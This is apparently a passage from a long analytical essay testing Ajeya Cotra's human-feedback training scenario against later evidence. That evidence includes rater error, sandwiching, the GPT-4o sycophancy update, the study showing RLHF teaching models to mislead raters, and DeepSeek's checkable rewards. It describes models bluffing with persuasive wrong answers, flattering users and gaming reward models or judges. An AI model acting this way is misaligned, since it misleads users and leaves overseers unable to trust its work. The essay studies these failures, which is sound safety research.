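The forum user Xander123 thought this evidence was far too weak to justify odds of about zero. Most of it was an expectation that hard tasks would stay hard as models grew, and such expectations are easy to get wrong. Xander123 accepted that research in some areas might involve long episodes and inaccurate human judgments, but pointed out that in some fields, such as mathematics, checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

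Factoring is a simple example of how an answer can be easier to check than to find. To find two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, a person without a better method may have to try dividing by all 24 primes up to 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. A long mathematical proof may take years to find, but a computer can check every step if somebody writes it in a suitable formal language.

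This is a strong reply to the complaint that feedback is hard to give. It helps less with the other two problems, because a perfect checker may still reject thousands of attempts before it accepts one, and each proof may take a long time to find. It also changes the recipe a little, since a company needs less human feedback when answers are easier to check by program. Success in mathematics might therefore support training on diverse tasks without showing that human raters are essential.

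Xander123's reply didn't prove that HFDT would work in fields where checking is hard, but it didn't have to in order to show that the odds were above zero. By August 2022, Cotra thought that automating most AI research might be enough to lead to PASTA, and much of that research consists of writing code whose results a computer can measure. If she was right, HFDT could lead to PASTA indirectly, even if the first systems couldn't complete the student's ten steps in every science.

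Another reader appealed to the history of language models. The transformer, the type of network behind them, had appeared only five years earlier, in 2017. Someone at that time could have made a very similar list of tasks that language models would never do, yet by 2022 the models could do many of them. The student answered that this reasoning would rule out the need for a breakthrough in any field at any time. The student added that the original transformer paper had compared a small network with a large one and found a big improvement, which suggested that making networks larger would help. The student thought the early work on RLHF offered no comparable evidence about how to overcome rare rewards and long episodes.

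Some results with larger models had been encouraging. Raters preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger model to those from their smaller one. But a summary is a single short reply, so this is weak evidence of how a model would handle an investigation that lasts for days. The reader then settled for a weaker position, that fundamental breakthroughs might or might not be necessary, and that any breakthroughs might leave Cotra's general picture intact. For example, a better kind of memory would be an important invention, but a company could use it in a model that it still trained by prediction, imitation and reward.

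### What researchers believed

The student and Cotra also disagreed about what other researchers thought. The student had talked to many senior and junior academics, and to some people at DeepMind and Google Brain. The student said the vast majority of them thought that scaling up language models, reinforcement learning and human feedback would not bring human-level AI much closer. A commenter who worked at OpenAI replied that they had never knowingly met a machine-learning researcher who gave HFDT no chance, but admitted that they were less likely to encounter such people in their surroundings. The student agreed, saying that OpenAI had bet heavily on one approach and would naturally attract people who believed in it.

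Both were probably describing their own acquaintances accurately. A company or university department tends to attract people with similar views, who then influence one another. Neither their conversations nor Cotra's can establish what most researchers believed.

The student also inferred from earlier surveys that most researchers doubted baseline HFDT could produce PASTA. Based on those surveys, the student thought most researchers did not expect human-level general intelligence within 10 or 20 years. But if baseline HFDT could produce PASTA, the student argued, it would very likely do so within ten years, because it needed no new ideas.

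This doesn't quite follow, because a researcher could consistently believe that HFDT would work and that the computing power it needs would remain unaffordable for 30 years. Cotra's footnote on how HFDT might fail mentions that the necessary model could be too large for anyone to afford soon, and in her 2020 forecast she tried to estimate when companies could afford the training.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collected opinions somewhat more systematically. It summarises interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which the interviewer asked people to give their own view of the world and not defer to others. Many expected the first human-level AI to be in the same family as GPT-4, probably larger, with some new tweaks and added software to let it act on its own. A smaller group thought bigger breakthroughs would have to come first.

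That fits Cotra's impression better than the student's, but these interviews took place after ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations. The answers are also compatible with several kinds of training. The interviewees' example of added software was AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to work through a list of tasks. Someone who expected a larger GPT-4 inside a program like that might have agreed with Cotra about pretraining but disagreed about how a model would learn to carry out long projects.

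## 2021 to 2026: how good the human raters had to be, and were

Cotra's story about Magma and Alex makes two assumptions about the people who rate Alex's work. The first, which is part of what Cotra called "HFDT scales far", is that their judgments, together with automatic rewards, are good enough to train a model that can do original research. The second is that their judgments contain systematic errors that a capable model can exploit to earn more reward. Much of her argument that the result would be dangerous depends on this second assumption.

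Both assumptions can be true, because raters can be right often enough to teach Alex a great deal and still make mistakes that it would gain from exploiting.

### One wrong approval in five

Suppose raters give an answer 1 point if they approve it and 0 if they reject it. They approve 90% of correct answers, 20% of wrong answers that come with a persuasive argument, and no obviously wrong answers.

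Magma trains Alex on 1,000 questions. Alex can answer 700 of them correctly whenever it tries. On the other 300, an honest attempt succeeds one time in ten and otherwise fails in an obvious way. On average, three possible strategies earn these points:

| Strategy | 700 easier questions | 300 harder questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue persuasively for a wrong answer every time | 140 | 60 | 200 |
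| Make an honest attempt every time | 630 | 27 | 657 |
| Answer the easier questions honestly and bluff on the harder ones | 630 | 60 | 690 |

Honest work earns more than three times as much as constant bluffing, so these raters can teach Alex a lot. But the mixed strategy earns the most. With that strategy, Magma loses the 30 correct answers that honest attempts at the harder questions would have produced, and Alex stops getting the practice that might have made it better at them.

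An honest attempt does better than bluffing if 0.9 times its chance of success is more than 0.2, so the chance must be above about 22%. If Magma hires more careful raters, who approve only one persuasive wrong answer in 20, the threshold falls to about 6%. Alex then does better by attempting the 300 harder questions honestly, but bluffing is still better on a question it has only a 2% chance of solving.

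Random mistakes would do much less harm. If raters gave the wrong verdict on one answer in five, whatever the answer looked like, correct answers would receive an average reward of 0.8 and incorrect answers 0.2. Training would be slower, but a persuasive wrong answer would receive no more reward on average than a clumsy one.

The one-in-five rate may also rise during training, even if the raters stay the same. Suppose a fifth of Alex's persuasive wrong answers contain invented statistics, which fool raters half the time, and the rest fool them one time in eight, so that raters approve one in five overall. Training then makes invented statistics more common, and once all the wrong answers contain them, raters approve half of those answers.

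By 2022 there was decent evidence that imperfect judgments could train a useful model. InstructGPT was a large improvement on GPT-3, even though its raters often disagreed. Cotra's evidence that people make systematic errors came mostly from everyday experience. People fall for quick fixes such as diet pills, neglect rare disasters, and are slow to deal with harms like air pollution that affect many people a little. A model running Magma's supply chain might therefore get more reward by making it visibly more efficient every day while leaving it more fragile in a rare crisis.

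### Experts on one side, beginners on the other

In 2021, a year before the HFDT essay, Cotra proposed that researchers start practising on models that already had more knowledge than their raters. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform some group of people at a particular task. Her example was GPT-3 giving medical advice. It had been trained on a lot of text about illness, so it could perhaps give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it might well answer someone who described their symptoms in the style of a random internet user. The people rating its advice might not know enough medicine to correct it.

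She wanted researchers to work on "fuzzy" tasks, where nobody could write down a simple formula for success. Go didn't qualify, because the result of a game is a good enough training signal even when no human can evaluate the program's moves.

Her main idea for an experiment was *sandwiching*, which places the model between people who know less than it does and people who know more:

1. Researchers choose a task, such as answering physics questions, and train a model on demonstrations and ratings from physicists. This shows how well the model can do.
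2. They try to match that performance using only people who know very little physics. These people can use AI tools, split the work into smaller questions or ask the model to explain itself.
3. Physicists check how close the second attempt came to the first.

Cotra agreed with a commenter that the second step should use no experts or data from them. Otherwise researchers could improve the result by quietly borrowing expert knowledge, which won't be available once models know more than every expert.

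The same commenter gave 80% odds that nobody would solve the problem in a general way without major conceptual progress. They compared it to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer knows the law and the owner knows what the business needs, but even after centuries of practice, the result is usually worse than a contract written by someone who knows both. Cotra thought too few people had worked on the AI version to tell whether it was easy or hard. Another commenter pointed out that the two groups may disagree on moral questions, in which case matching the experts wouldn't show that anything had improved.

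In an October 2021 essay, Cotra asked for proposals to enhance human feedback. One idea was to collect judgments that people made after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, train a model on them in that order, and test whether it could satisfy people who had thought for five hours. She also explained why raters couldn't simply reject whatever they didn't understand. Doing so would rule out complicated financial contracts that amounted to theft, but it would also rule out a lot of valuable work, and a competitor that trained its model to maximize profit might then win.

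### Why better raters might not be enough

In 2022, Cotra was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching as a line of research, but she argued in the *Appendices* that the simpler remedies would only change which errors were worth exploiting.

The most obvious remedy is to use better-informed raters. Magma could have Alex answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know better decide the reward, so that flattering the flat-earthers would lose points. Magma could also repeat this at higher levels, with sixth-graders rating how honestly Alex treats third-graders, ninth-graders rating how honestly it treats sixth-graders, and so on. Eventually, Alex might learn always to be honest, in case someone wiser was checking.

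Cotra objected that the sequence has to end somewhere. Alex would understand that Magma can only hire people who exist, and could aim to satisfy the best-informed of them. She imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Even if the only raters were the most brilliant scholars of the age, Alex would probably get more reward by hiding evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Magma could also require Alex to justify its actions, though decisive proofs are rare outside mathematics and physics. Cotra thought persuasive arguments were probably more accurate on average, but she didn't know of anyone who believed the most persuasive papers were reliably the most correct. Raters can also be wrong about what counts as good evidence, as the medieval scholars would have been if they had settled questions of astronomy by quoting scripture.

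A third suggestion was to hire very different raters so that their biases cancelled out. For example, a conservative might rate answers that Alex had given to a liberal. Cotra accepted that this could make Alex more cautious, because it would be less sure who it had to please. But Alex might pick up clues about who was rating it, and nearly everyone shares some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery.

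These arguments depend on Alex understanding its raters well enough to predict their mistakes, which the models of 2022 couldn't do reliably. They also show only that some dishonest answers would get more reward, not how often training would find them. If Magma's best raters were wrong about one answer in 10,000, the incentive would still exist, but Alex might rarely come across it.

### Agreeable answers and the GPT-4o update

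*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with an opinion they have just expressed. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people comparing answers preferred sycophantic ones to correct ones at significant rates. Researchers have since found sycophancy in many other settings, including medical conversations, political questions and theorem proving, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

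A small preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. If training finds the best possible balance between the reward model's score and the drift penalty, whose strength is β, it multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

e^(score / β)

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and the reward model scores those answers 0.2 points higher than the rest. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the model now agrees 88% of the time, even though the raters' preference hasn't changed.

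*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because a choice between two answers can't show whether the chosen one was better or just more agreeable. This is a good reason to doubt that more comparisons of the same kind would help, but a company can also reward a model for things other than raters' preferences.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combined several reward signals to train GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. These signals took into account whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them.

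A ChatGPT update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 added another reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which effectively made users into raters. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company thought that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made the problem worse. OpenAI didn't identify the main signal or publish a test of each change alone, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

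The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial couldn't correct for the bias in the thumbs data, because OpenAI judged the model partly by the same thumbs, along with side-by-side preferences and usage.

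By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is strong evidence that people's judgments contain errors that training can amplify in a real product. It took only answers that varied in how agreeable they were and a reward that slightly favoured the agreeable ones, not a model with a detailed understanding of its raters. However, OpenAI could see the problem within days because excessive flattery is easy to recognise once someone looks for it, whereas a wrong answer with a good argument is harder to spot.

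### Three minutes to judge an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training with human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

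For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming they didn't have enough human judgments, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because their raters also relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved | All judgments that were mistaken |
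|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate, although people approved more of them. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs, so neither group had become lazy.

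The trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. One answer cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater approved it because of those statistics. The models' programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious problems with the reading experiment. The training software had cut each passage to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They estimated that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model hadn't seen the passage, so it could learn to favor answers that sounded right but not to tell whether they were correct.

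They repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, using a newer language model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer setup but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something besides the missing text.

The original researchers replied that cutting long inputs was common in training software. They had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained also lacked the passage. Cotra was worried about a model that knows the truth when its rater doesn't, but in the reading experiment usually neither had enough information.

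The critique doesn't fully overturn the 2024 result. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also accepted that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this had already happened in products that learned from their users. In the programming task, the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would have been somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the better evidence, although its training reward came from two tests and only imitated human judgment.

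AI assistance might have helped Wen's raters, who had none. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had used models to write critiques that showed raters possible flaws in an answer. Wen and colleagues point out that Saunders's team tested these critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most later methods of assisting raters were not tested on such errors. Critiques that catch ordinary mistakes may be of little use against errors that survived training because people overlook them.

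### Specialists, scoring guides and model judges

Almost anyone could have rated the Atari clips of 2017 for the minimum wage. Wen's readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a mistaken one, or between $30 and $60 an hour at 20 judgments an hour. A programmer who was correct and fully confident earned $9 for up to ten minutes' work, or $54 an hour if each task took the full ten minutes. These rates come from one academic experiment that paid extra for accuracy, and AI companies may pay their specialists quite differently.

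Skilled raters can agree closely and still be wrong. In the programming task, the correlation between two people's judgments was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between their judgments and whether the program worked was only 0.49. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two raters would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. They agreed much more than that, so they must often have made the same mistakes. Training can exploit shared errors like these, and a company that measured only agreement would miss them.

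A specialist can save time by writing a scoring guide, often called a *rubric*, for somebody else to apply. For the calendar bug, the guide might include points for returning 29 for February 2024, returning 28 for February 2100 and running without crashing. A reviewer who has forgotten the rule about century years could then reject the repair that treats every fourth year as a leap year.

The "somebody else" can be another AI model. *PhysMaster* (2025), which describes an AI system for physics research, includes the instructions for such a judge. For each task, the judge lists which items in the guide the answer satisfies, names the main type of error, gives a reason of one to three sentences "grounded only in the rubrics", and scores the answer from 0 to 100. The developers used this judge to test the system, but a company could use such scores as a reward.

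A strict guide makes judgments more consistent, but it leads judges to repeat the mistakes of whoever wrote it. If the specialist forgets the year 2100, every judge that follows the guide will pass the faulty repair, while a reviewer free to use their own knowledge might notice the fault.

Model judges can score far more work than people can, but they also make mistakes that training can amplify. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that training on a model's judgments replaces human preferences with that model's approximation of them, including its blind spots. The model in training may then learn to get high scores from the judge without doing what people want. Updating the judge during training doesn't necessarily help, because the two models can end up with the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues suggest that the basic flaw in all such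 rewards is that they reduce many qualities to one score. A valid proof and a convincing fake may receive the same score, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce.

Human feedback in 2025 and 2026 could mean a user pressing a button, a specialist checking an answer for ten minutes, or a model applying a guide that a specialist had written months earlier. Cotra's baseline had allowed for some of this. But when a model applies the guide, no person looks at the individual answer, so no one can object to something unexpected in it.

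### When the answer key was wrong

Plenty of time doesn't guarantee that specialists will be right either. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One contributor needed about a day to adapt a calculation from a paper he had co-written.

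The researchers wanted to avoid using a model as a judge, because it could introduce errors, so they made nearly every problem end in a number that was hard to guess. A computer could compare each answer with the expert's. For example, they added specific masses and speeds to a problem about particles called axions turning into light, so that the answer was a pair of numbers instead of a formula.

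OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

If a company had used the original answers as rewards, it would have penalised Astra for being right. Suppose three of the 50 answers were wrong. A model that solved every problem correctly would score 94%, while a model that also reproduced the experts' three mistakes would score 100%. This is a mild version of Cotra's example of the medieval Church, in which saying what the raters believe is rewarded more than saying what is true.

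The physicists, unlike Cotra's imagined churchmen, changed their minds when they looked again. They could redo the calculation and find the error, which was easier than solving the problem without knowing where to look. Raters who are less capable than a model can therefore still learn from it, at least in fields where they can check the steps. But they need a reason to recheck, and the physicists did so because Astra disagreed with them. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, the comparison would have counted the mistake as correct.

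These problems test only part of a physicist's work, since somebody had already chosen the question and turned it into a calculation with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues thought that the agents of 2026 were much weaker at deciding what to work on. When asked for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find uninteresting, and they weren't good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when they got stuck. The researchers based this on experience and conversations and couldn't quantify it. It would be hard to use an answer key to train a model to choose better problems, and physicists only partly agree on which problems are interesting.

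## 2024 to 2026: automatically checked rewards and a wider range of tasks

From 2024, AI companies used automatic checks as rewards in reinforcement learning on a very large scale. For example, a program can compare a model's numerical answer with an answer key in a fraction of a second. Cotra's recipe allowed for automatic rewards, but she expected human judgments to matter more than they did in this new training.

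### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. It solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning.

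The announcement didn't explain where the rewards came from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, was much more open. It describes two models. R1-Zero learned only from problems that a program could score. R1, the version for the public, went through longer training that also covered conversation and writing.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. A program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem against a reference answer, and checked code by running it on a set of tests. DeepSeek avoided a reward model because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models during long training.

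R1-Zero also skipped imitation training. Cotra had included imitation because a model that presses keys at random almost never succeeds, but R1-Zero already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have picked up some worked reasoning indirectly. Pretraining had therefore provided the starting ability that Cotra expected to come from imitation, at least for questions that a model can answer in writing. This is weaker evidence about operating a computer, because web pages record much less of how people do it.

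### Eight answers to one question

DeepSeek trained both models with a method called group relative policy optimisation. It works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The strength of the push on each answer, its advantage, is

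advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the model writes eight answers, two of them correct. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

- Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73.
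- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58.

Training pushes each correct answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong answer down. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rarer successes get a stronger push. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct answer.

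If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Engineers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 will contain at least one success only about 15% of the time.

The group average replaces the critic, the part of the network in Ngo and colleagues' account that estimates how much reward is still to come. DeepSeek left it out partly because a critic is usually about as large as the model it helps to train, so using one takes a lot of computation. A critic also has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is difficult when a model that reasons at length may reverse itself halfway through. Cotra's Alex made this kind of prediction to cope with very long episodes. DeepSeek instead had the model finish the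 same problem many times, which is much easier for an exam question than for a scientific investigation that lasts 12 days.

The method still penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, but very weakly. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight to 0.001 and replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on a later model, reports that mathematics training can go better with no drift penalty. Stiennon and colleagues needed the penalty because their reward model overvalued summaries unlike those it was trained on. A program that compares two numbers doesn't have that weakness, so the model can safely move much further from where it started.

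### The gains, and how far practice has moved since

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Human raters spending a minute on each answer would have needed almost 89,000 hours. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, although DeepSeek had not shown it how.

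R1-Zero wrote poorly, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the pretrained model and alternated between training on selected examples and reinforcement learning. The table shows the scores after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares replies to everyday requests.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
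|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, first stage | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, second stage | Reinforcement learning, mainly for reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, third stage | About 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

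Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers raised the model's score by 15 points on AIME, a math competition, but by less than six on AlpacaEval, which tests everyday requests. The last training stage, which included general requests, added 25 points on AlpacaEval and less than two on AIME.

Newer models have since surpassed most of these results. By December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.1% on the 2025 AIME and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 95.0%, so the exam could do little to distinguish the best models. A variant of V3.2 that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems.

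DeepSeek also changed its training, combining reasoning, work with software tools and general requests in a single stage of reinforcement learning. It first trained specialist models in separate fields, then used their outputs to train one general model. This approach falls between Cotra's single scientist model and the more specialised systems she thought more likely.

DeepSeek's budget for reinforcement learning had grown to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes consistent gains to the larger budget. In August 2022, Cotra thought this stage would need many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. Reinforcement learning was no longer a small final adjustment, although its cost doesn't show how much data it used, since a model can spend a lot of computation on a few problems.

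### What people still do

Cotra had expected that even training on mathematics would need human raters to judge how close an answer was to being correct. DeepSeek used a program for this instead. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that strong reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation rather than large-scale human annotation.

That departs from what Cotra expected, but DeepSeek achieved it partly by choosing problems whose answers were easy to check. It left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness was hard to check, and its science questions were all multiple choice. Comparing answers with an answer key, as DeepSeek did, would not have worked on the Olympiad problems in Cotra's example. The later variant that reached the gold-medal level used a separate reward method for proofs.

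Writing has no answer key, and DeepSeek considered it a clear case where a reliable reward is hard to build. It called large-scale reinforcement learning for such tasks an open challenge. For these tasks in R1, DeepSeek had people create examples for the model to copy, then ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. In the final stage of training, it used rewards for general requests only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

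These rewards were supposed to capture human preferences, but even here people did little of the judging. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model, V3, compare pairs of answers four times each, with the answers in random order to prevent a bias toward whichever came first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. By V3.2, a model scored answers to general requests using a separate scoring guide for each prompt.

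Even measuring progress in writing still depends on the preferences of a person or a model, because no program can test which of two news stories is better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares texts by DeepSeek's next large model with texts by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 527 comparisons of reports written in Chinese, DeepSeek's model won 350 and Gemini won 162. In 51 comparisons of news stories, DeepSeek's model won 27 and Gemini won 22.

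People also worked on R1's style. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning to sound more natural, a model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language. This made R1 slightly worse at solving problems, but readers preferred the single-language reasoning.

Much of the remaining human work happens before training begins. For bug fixes, DeepSeek used real reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A programmer had to notice and describe the bug, and somebody had to write tests to show whether a repair worked. No person looks at the model's repair when it passes those tests, but the reward still reflects what those programmers thought was worth checking.

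For programming contests, DeepSeek didn't have the organisers' tests, so it used a model to generate new ones. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that caught known wrong solutions. This is a sensible way to build a check without a specialist, but it works best against mistakes people have already made. For example, if none of the known wrong calendar programs failed for the year 2100, this method might not select a test for that year.

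The shift from human raters to programs has reduced the human judgment used in training and moved the rest earlier, because whoever writes a test has to predict what might go wrong before the model has done anything.

### Why the tasks had to be varied

Training a model only on AIME math problems wouldn't make it a scientist, even if every answer were checked perfectly. Cotra's recipe therefore also depends on the assumption that training on a wide enough range of hard tasks produces general skill.

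She expected variety and difficulty to have the same effect as in pretraining, where together they keep a model from succeeding through memorisation and crude statistics alone. A model that only had to predict New York Times wedding announcements, for example, could memorise them.

More varied training can also make an agent less likely to learn the wrong goal. In an experiment that Cotra describes in the *Appendices*, researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow. When they later gave it a choice, the agent went for yellow objects instead of gems. If the gems had come in many colours, it would have been more likely to learn to look for their shape.

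Some researchers hoped that variety would remove errors in the rewards in the same way. Cotra doubted it. Variety makes a trick that exploits one checker less useful, but it makes the general habit of finding out what a checker measures, and producing that, more useful. If a company trains a model in ten fields, and the checker in each field has a different flaw, the trick helps with only a tenth of the tasks, while the habit helps with all of them.

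She thought this could make matters worse. On a narrow set of tasks, a model may do well with simple habits, and engineers could perhaps choose tasks in which honesty always earned the highest reward. A varied curriculum with unfamiliar situations gives the model more reason to work out, each time, how to maximize its reward. The planning ability that makes it useful to a company would also make it better at exploiting mistakes.

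### Where tens of thousands of tasks come from

In a training environment, the model needs something to act on, such as a program with a bug, as well as a task and a way to score the result. DeepSeek published unusually detailed numbers for the tasks on which V3.2 learned to act as an agent, using search engines, programming tools and other software:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Software the model acts in | Source of the instructions |
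|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated by models |
| Repairing and changing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General tasks with tools | 4,417 | Constructed | Generated by models |

Models wrote the instructions for 64% of the 85,267 tasks, and DeepSeek took the other 36% from the internet. None of these instructions came from conversations with users, although DeepSeek added some search examples from its older helpfulness data. Around 95% of the tasks used real software, such as a working search engine, so the task environments were more realistic than the instructions.

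The software repairs are closest to real work, because programmers had reported the problems. DeepSeek started from millions of pairs of bug reports and proposed fixes. An AI agent installed each program and ran its tests, and DeepSeek kept the task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any test that had passed before. R1's training had included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software issues, and V3.2 solved 73.1%. Much else changed between the two models, so not all of that gain can be attributed to the extra tasks.

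DeepSeek needed a different method for search questions. One AI agent picked an obscure subject, looked it up and wrote a question with an answer. Other agents tried to answer the question, and another checked all the answers by searching. DeepSeek kept the question only if the original answer was right and all the others were wrong.

The general tasks come from 1,827 constructed environments. In DeepSeek's published example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second day's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have a rating of at least 4.0, and the afternoon ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser if the hotel is cheaper.

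An AI agent built each of these environments. It filled a database, wrote tools for using it, and then created a task, a solution and a program to check solutions. It made the task harder in stages and corrected the solution or the checker whenever the two disagreed. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 could solve at least once in 100 attempts. They were still difficult. On a sample of 50, an experimental version of V3.2 solved 12% at the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

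A trip that satisfies all these rules is hard to find but easy to check, and DeepSeek chose the general tasks because they have this property. The checker can add up prices, but it can't assess whether the traveller will enjoy the trip unless somebody turns enjoyment into a rule. An environment generator could produce thousands more tasks like this one without covering the business advice or novel-writing on Cotra's list.

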